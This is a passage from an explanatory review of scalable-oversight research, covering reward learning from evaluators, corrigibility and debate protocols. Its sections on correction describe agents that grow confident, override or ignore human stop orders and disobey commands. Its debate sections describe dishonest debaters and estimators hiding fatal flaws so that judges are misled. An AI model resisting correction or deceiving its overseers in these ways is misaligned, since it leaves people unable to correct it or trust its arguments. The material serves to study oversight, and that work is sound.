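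Nobody knows an evaluator's exact concepts and beliefs, so Lang and Forré weaken the requirement that the learner know them. Belief model A covers belief model B if, for every set of weights in B, some set of weights in A gives the same true values and the same feedback. A learner can use a model that covers the true one in its place. If the covering model leaves no ambiguity, any weights in it that reproduce the feedback also give the correct values.

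The learner therefore doesn't have to identify the evaluator's concepts. For example, the evaluator may think only of "vulnerabilities", while the learner's model distinguishes memory errors from database attacks. The learner's model still covers the evaluator's because it can give both kinds the same weight. But the finer model may need more varied feedback. If the evaluator notices only memory errors, the feedback is enough to infer the weight of all vulnerabilities under the evaluator's coarser model, but not the weight of database attacks under the finer one.

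Covering is still a form of realizability, since the model must reproduce the evaluator's values and beliefs exactly. Lang and Forré leave an approximate version to future work. The main theory also assumes exact numerical scores for everything the evaluator sees, so it shows what could be learned from the feedback but doesn't bound the number of answers needed.

They suggest building a covering model from a large AI model. Its internal activations would serve as the features, and a second version of the model would imitate the evaluator's understanding. The second version could be the same model prompted to think like a typical evaluator, or an earlier, less capable training checkpoint. Developers would fit reward weights to the second version's activations, then apply them to the original model's activations.

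Lang and Forré report no experiments, and they call the imitation step the most speculative part of their proposal. A prompt may change what a model writes without changing its internal representations in the right way. The method could also require a lot of feedback. If the activations vary in 4,000 independent directions, the developers need at least 4,000 evaluated examples, even without noise.

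### When an agent stops accepting correction

A wrong model of the person can also affect whether an agent accepts correction. Suppose an agent thinks that an action has a 70% chance of being worth 10 and a 30% chance of being worth −10. On average, acting without oversight is worth 4. Letting a person block the action is worth 7 if the person always knows whether it is good or bad, and 6 if they are wrong 10% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used this kind of reasoning to argue that an agent uncertain about its reward has an incentive to let people switch it off.

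The incentive to defer disappears as the agent becomes confident. At 99% confidence, acting alone is worth 9.8 and deferring to the fallible person is worth 8.9. Acting alone is reasonable if the confidence is justified, but an agent with the wrong candidates can become just as confident in a false one.

For example, suppose the false 50% candidate from the start of this section implies that an action is good, and the 80% candidate implies that it is bad. If the agent expects people's objections to be right 90% of the time, each objection divides its odds that the action is good by 9. After 100 answers, the person would have to object four times before the agent considered the action more likely bad than good, even if it treated every objection as independent evidence. After 1,000 answers, the person would have to object 39 times.

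*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives orders and may disobey them. The paper proves that if the robot's model is correct, the best policy does at least as well on average as always obeying, and better if the person sometimes makes mistakes. The robot gains this advantage only by disobeying some orders.

They also find that a robot obeys less than it should when its model leaves out features that the person cares about. Suppose three options score −1, 0 and 1 on both of the features the robot knows. If reward is a weighted sum of these features, the middle option can never be the single best one. A person who orders it because it is the quietest will seem to be making a mistake, so the robot overrides them. If its model included noise, the robot could make sense of the order. Adding irrelevant features to the model makes the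 robot more obedient, because they give it more ways to explain an order.

Milli and colleagues therefore recommend giving robots more features than they are likely to need. The extra features slow learning, but the robot still did better than one that always obeys.

They also propose a test for missing features. A robot acting on the reward function that makes the person's orders most likely should obey almost any first order. If it would refuse one, it is probably missing a feature and should go back to obeying. With this estimate, the robot's actions also don't change if it is wrong about how consistent the person is. But the test detects a missing feature only when the known features can't explain the order. If the person had ordered the top-scoring option because it was quiet, the robot would have obeyed and learned the wrong reason.

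A simpler safeguard is to make the agent obey every stop command, whatever it has inferred. Mistaken stops would then lose some value, which is probably acceptable when the agent can resume later and the action it planned is irreversible. The rule doesn't depend on the agent's candidates being right, but it protects people only if they notice the problem in time to give the command.

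## Assumptions about the judge in debate and task decomposition

People may miss problems in an AI's work when it is too long or difficult for them to check. Task decomposition splits a hard judgment into easier ones and combines the answers. In debate, two AI systems argue for opposite conclusions before a weaker judge, usually a person. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way to train AI systems on tasks that people can't judge directly. The debaters look for each other's mistakes, so the judge may have to assess only one small step.

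The theorems about debate promise a correct verdict with very little human effort. They rely on some or all of these premises:

- The judge decides small steps correctly.
- The argument splits into such steps.
- The honest debater can find the flaw in a false argument.
- Small errors about the steps don't swing the conclusion.

### One check in a million steps

Suppose an AI reviews a contract and writes out its reasoning in about a million steps, each based on two earlier ones. An opponent names one step as wrong, and the judge checks only that step. If the conclusion is false, at least one step must be wrong and the opponent can name it, but if every step is right, the opponent has no error to name.

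*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) counts the bits the judge must read. Naming one of a million steps takes 20 bits. Checking it takes 3 more, one for the step's result and one for each of its two inputs. With a billion steps, the total rises to only 33 bits. This result assumes all-powerful debaters and a judge who never makes a mistake.

### Doubly-efficient debate

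Real debaters have limited computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) proves that an honest debater can win with little more work than the task requires, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. When human judgments are fixed, the protocol has three steps.

1. The first debater carries out the task and writes down every step. Where the task calls for human judgment, it predicts what a person would say.
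2. The second debater names a step that it considers wrong.
3. The judge checks that step, asking a person if it involves human judgment.

The protocol uses a constant number of human answers, however long the task is. Classic theorems about checking a single powerful system do not hold when the task depends on human judgment, so the protocol uses two competing systems. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) has since extended some single-system protocols to such tasks.

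People don't all give the same answer, so a second version of the protocol uses probabilities. In the paper's example, the first debater, an AI, reviews studies on whether caffeine helps college students learn. It excludes one study and predicts that 75% of people would find a clear flaw in the study's methods. If the opponent challenges this prediction, human raters judge the study, and the first debater wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to 75%.

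This version needs the last premise in the list. If every probability is off by at most δ, the probability of the final answer must change by at most Kδ for some constant K. The number of human answers grows like K² and doesn't depend on the length of the argument. With K = 1, the protocol as printed needs about 20 million answers to settle one challenge, because the judge must detect a discrepancy of 1/600. A tighter proof could lower this figure, but detecting such a small difference would still take hundreds of thousands of answers. A conclusion that requires 100 judgments to all be "yes" can have a K of 100, which multiplies the number of answers by 10,000.

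The theorem also treats human judgment as the standard of correctness. It guarantees the verdict people would reach if they checked every step, including any systematic mistakes they would make. Suppose people would wrongly reject one sound step in the million-step argument. A random spot check would almost certainly miss that step, but a clever opponent would point it out. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open the problem of judges who are wrong about some questions. Irving likewise warns that systematic human bias can make the underlying reasoning unsafe, whether or not training by debate reproduces that reasoning faithfully.

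The debater must also write out the whole argument in steps that a person could check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that such an argument can be far too long to produce, even when the AI's own computation is short.

### Flaws that neither debater can find

Recursive debate avoids writing out the whole argument. One debater splits a claim into a few subclaims, the opponent picks one to dispute, and they repeat this until the judge can decide. If each split halves the argument, twenty rounds can narrow a million steps to one. But at each split, the opponent must know which half contains the flaw.

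In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano tested debate with human debaters and judges on physics questions. They found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and illustrate it with a very large product of two unknown primes. A standard test shows that this number isn't prime without revealing its factors. The dishonest debater claims that it is prime because it has no prime factor below some value X and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these subclaims is false, but would have to factor the number to find out which.

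In the physics debates, the dishonest debater could pick a subclaim that would probably be true if their answer were right and had about a 50% chance of being true if it were wrong. They then argued that it was true and supported their answer. After several repetitions, they were either defending something true or had multiple false assumptions to build on, and neither side knew which assumptions were false.

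Honest arguments can look much the same to the judge. In two examples, the honest argument had around 30 steps when less than half of it had been written out, and the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a step to favour the honest side. If an argument needs all 60 of its steps to hold and the judge is independently 99% sure of each, the judge can be only about 55% sure of the conclusion.

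Barnes and Christiano published examples but no accuracy figures, so we can't tell how often judges were misled. But the examples are good evidence against assuming that an honest debater can always find the flaw. Barnes and Christiano conclude that we can trust an argument only if random checking would expose its flaws, either because the argument is short or because it would take many flaws to overturn it.

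### Giving probabilities instead of finding the flaw

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) presents a protocol that relies on arguments that a few flaws can't overturn. One AI, the prover, makes the argument, and another, the estimator, only has to say how likely each part is to be true.

1. The prover answers the question, and the estimator gives a probability that the answer is "yes".
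2. The prover splits the claim into subclaims. The estimator gives a joint probability distribution, which covers every combination of true and false subclaims.
3. The protocol compares this distribution with the estimator's earlier probability for the whole claim. If they disagree, the prover earns a reward for correctly saying whether the earlier figure was too high or too low.
4. The prover picks one subclaim, and steps 2 and 3 repeat for it.
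5. A person judges the last subclaim. The prover earns a reward if it correctly said in which direction the estimator was wrong.

The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. Suppose the prover hides one false subclaim among ten, and neither side can identify it. The estimator can assign all its probability to cases where exactly one subclaim is false, with a 10% chance for each, which correctly gives the whole claim no chance of being true. If the prover picks a subclaim and bets that its 90% chance of being true is too low, the prover gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, for an average of zero. The estimator needs the joint distribution because treating the subclaims as independent, each with a 90% chance of being true, would give the whole claim a 35% chance.

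But a dishonest estimator can say the same about ten subclaims that are all true. The honest prover can then expose an error of only 0.1 on any one of them, even though the estimator's error about the whole claim is 1.

The theorem therefore requires stability. A split is ρ-stable if the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, no matter how the errors are correlated. This is different from the stability of calibration rules discussed earlier. An earlier version of the paper defined stability using conditional probabilities, which made its main theorem wrong. The July 2026 version corrects this.

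### A stable tree and an unstable one

Consider two arguments with three subclaims each, where each subclaim depends on three further claims. All nine claims at the bottom are true.

- A drug works if at least two of three lines of evidence support it. Each line supports it if at least two of its three studies do.
- A program is secure only if all three of its modules are. Each module is secure only if all three of its functions are.

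Suppose a dishonest estimator says that the conclusion is certainly false and keeps its other figures consistent with that. For the drug, two of the three lines must fail, so it gives each line a 2/3 chance of failing. It then gives each study within the line that the prover picks a 4/9 chance of failing. When a person checks one study and finds it sound, this exposes an error of 4/9. For the program, only one module has to be insecure, so the estimator gives each module a 1/3 chance of being the insecure one and each function a 1/9 chance. Checking a function therefore exposes an error of only 1/9.

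The lie therefore shrinks by a factor of ρ = 1.5 per level in the first tree and ρ = 3 in the second. The protocol multiplies the available reward by a chosen ρ in each round, so that the last check can outweigh the prover's earlier losses. The table gives the prover's average payoff for a correct answer.

| Argument | ρ used for the rewards | Estimator is honest | Estimator says the conclusion is false |
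|---|---|---|---|
| Drug | 1.5 | 0.30 | 0.44 |
| Program | 1.5 | 0.30 | 0.11 |
| Program | 3 | 0.04 | 0.11 |

The estimator does better when this payoff is low, so lying helps it only in the middle row. Setting ρ = 3 makes honesty the better policy for the program too, but reduces the reward for a correct answer to 0.04. The number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows like ρ^d for a tree of depth d. For the program, this is no better than checking branches at random.

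Long computations have the same difficulty. If we split a computation in half, both halves must be right, so ρ is 2, and 20 levels of splitting give a factor of 2^20, or about a million. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest machine-checked proofs for mathematical claims and debate for conclusions that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

Without a stable argument, the protocol may reject a correct answer, but the estimator can still defeat false ones. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) outlines how a developer might argue that a system trained by debate is safe, and it too relies on the stability assumption.

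The estimator can need much more computation than the prover. The bound includes a factor of q × 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims per split. This factor is about 1,500 for three subclaims and 11 billion for ten. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) lists reducing the estimator's computation as an open problem. The proof also constructs the estimator using a procedure that needs the true answers, so it shows that a good estimator exists but not that training will find it.

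In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train a prover and an estimator. They used language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and questions about long reading passages, with a stronger AI model in place of the human judge. The smallest model stayed around 60% accurate as an estimator and hardly changed as a prover during training. In a sample debate from a larger model, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support.

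Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between the protocol's incentives and the way such models learn, and say that scale alone doesn't explain it. Their evidence for this is weak, since they used small models and shallow trees and didn't test obfuscated arguments. They also trained the estimator directly on the accuracy of its probabilities instead of on the protocol's own rewards. The prover barely learned, so the experiment can't show what a well-trained one would do, but it does show that the incentives alone weren't enough to make these models learn.

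### How well judges do

The best results with human judges come from reading comprehension. In a 2023 experiment by Michael and colleagues, people who had read a story debated its interpretation before judges who could see only the passages the debaters quoted. The judges were right 84% of the time, compared with 74% when a single expert argued for an answer that was wrong half the time. Khan and colleagues reported in 2024 that human judges of debates between AI models reached 88% accuracy, compared with 60% without help. AI judges reached 76%, compared with 48%.

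These judges lacked information that a quotation could supply. The results therefore support the premise that judges decide small steps correctly when the evidence is easy to check, but provide less evidence about steps too difficult for the judge.

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested that harder case with AI judges. It used 620 difficult multiple-choice questions, many at graduate level, on which two stronger models disagreed and exactly one was right. The weaker judge saw the models' arguments and chose an answer.

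| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Two independent arguments | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |
| Stronger adviser's original answer | 64.6% |

Choosing between the two advisers' answers at random would score 50%, so the debates gave these judges no useful guidance about which adviser to believe. The first premise failed here, but this wasn't a direct test of the theorems, because the advisers argued for fixed positions over five turns instead of narrowing the dispute to a single checkable step.

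In disagreement resolution, the advisers work together each turn to find the crux of their dispute, and each may keep its answer or adopt the other's. They agreed in at least 96% of cases, and one of the judges accepted the shared answer 605 of 607 times. The judge therefore added almost nothing, and it nearly always accepted the shared answer even when that answer was wrong. The method did better than debate in 10 of 12 comparisons, but stronger judges did about 3 points better with debate.

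Jiang and colleagues prove that cooperation is at least as good as debate for sufficiently weak judges if the advisers are well calibrated. They assume that the advisers generally follow instructions and reason reliably, so the result doesn't cover the dishonest systems that debate is meant to expose.

The experiment's data also cast doubt on the calibration premise. One step of the proof shows that an adviser's error rate is at most four times the mean squared error of its stated confidence. That squared error was between 0.24 and 0.27 for each adviser, averaged over all the moves in the experiment, so the bound is close to 100% and guarantees almost nothing. The advisers were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

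### Subtasks that experts still dispute

Decomposition is less useful if the parts are still hard to judge. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) raise this objection about using AI agents for safety research. One subtask might be to decide how relevant an experiment on one model is to whether the next model is secretly pursuing its own goals. Experts may disagree about this even after reading all the evidence.

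Their second objection is that errors in different subtasks may have a common cause. Suppose ten papers each have a 10% chance of missing a dangerous fault. If the errors are independent, all ten miss it only once in ten billion cases. But if all ten rely on the same theory, which has a 5% chance of being wrong, and would all miss the fault if it is wrong, the chance that all ten miss it is at least 5%.

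Bowkis and colleagues also offer the reply that decomposition is still useful as long as people judge each subtask more accurately than the whole task. They consider it an open question how often this is true in safety research.

However, easier subtasks aren't enough by themselves. Suppose people judge a whole question correctly 75% of the time, and the question splits into five true subclaims, each of which people judge correctly 80% of the time.

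| What the conclusion requires | How errors occur | Conclusion correct |
|---|---|---|
| Most of the five | Independently | 94% |
| Most of the five | All together | 80% |
| Most of the five | In the most harmful pattern | 67% |
| All five | Independently | 33% |

In the third row, a third of the time people misjudge three random subclaims, and the rest of the time they make no mistakes. Each subclaim is still easier than the whole question, but splitting the question makes the result worse. The reply is therefore right only if the conclusion doesn't depend on every part and the errors aren't too strongly correlated.

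Stability limits the damage from correlation. When a majority of the five subclaims is enough to support the conclusion, ρ is 5/3, so a 20% error rate on each subclaim can cause an error rate of at most 33% in the conclusion. Prover-estimator debate can also represent correlations between the subclaims of a single split, but the computation required grows too quickly with the number of subclaims for it to handle ten related papers at once.

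### Many people and many objectives

Debate theorems usually assume one standard of judgment, that of a single correct and unbiased judge. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) studies a setting that doesn't require such a judge. N agents, including people and AI systems, have to agree on M objectives. They start with different beliefs and exchange messages until, with high probability, their expected scores on each objective are within ε of one another. Part of the analysis covers agents with limited computing power and noisy messages.

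Nayebi proves that some problems require on the order of

M × N² × log(1/ε)

bits of communication, whatever method the agents use. Doubling the number of objectives doubles this cost, and doubling the number of agents quadruples it. Nayebi concludes that trying to encode all human values is intractable and that people should agree on a small set of objectives first.

The formula alone doesn't show that the amount of communication required is prohibitive. For 10 agents, 10 objectives and ε = 0.1, it gives about 3,300 bits, ignoring constants, or less than a page of text. For the same case, the paper's general method has an upper bound of order 10¹⁴ messages if the allowed failure probability is 10%. The amount actually required could be anywhere between these figures. Nayebi proves that, for one natural class of methods, it also grows with the number of possible situations, which is about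 a billion if 30 yes-or-no features describe each one.

Unlike debate, the analysis assumes that nobody lies, though it drops the assumption of a perfect judge. Its criterion also measures agreement rather than correctness, so ten people who share a false belief satisfy it immediately.

Nayebi also argues that uniform sampling will miss rare situations in which an AI's behaviour is very harmful. For example, 10,000 random checks have a 90% chance of missing a situation that occurs once in 100,000 cases. Nayebi therefore recommends concentrating oversight on the cases most important for safety. A debate opponent can direct the judge to these cases, but only if it can find them.
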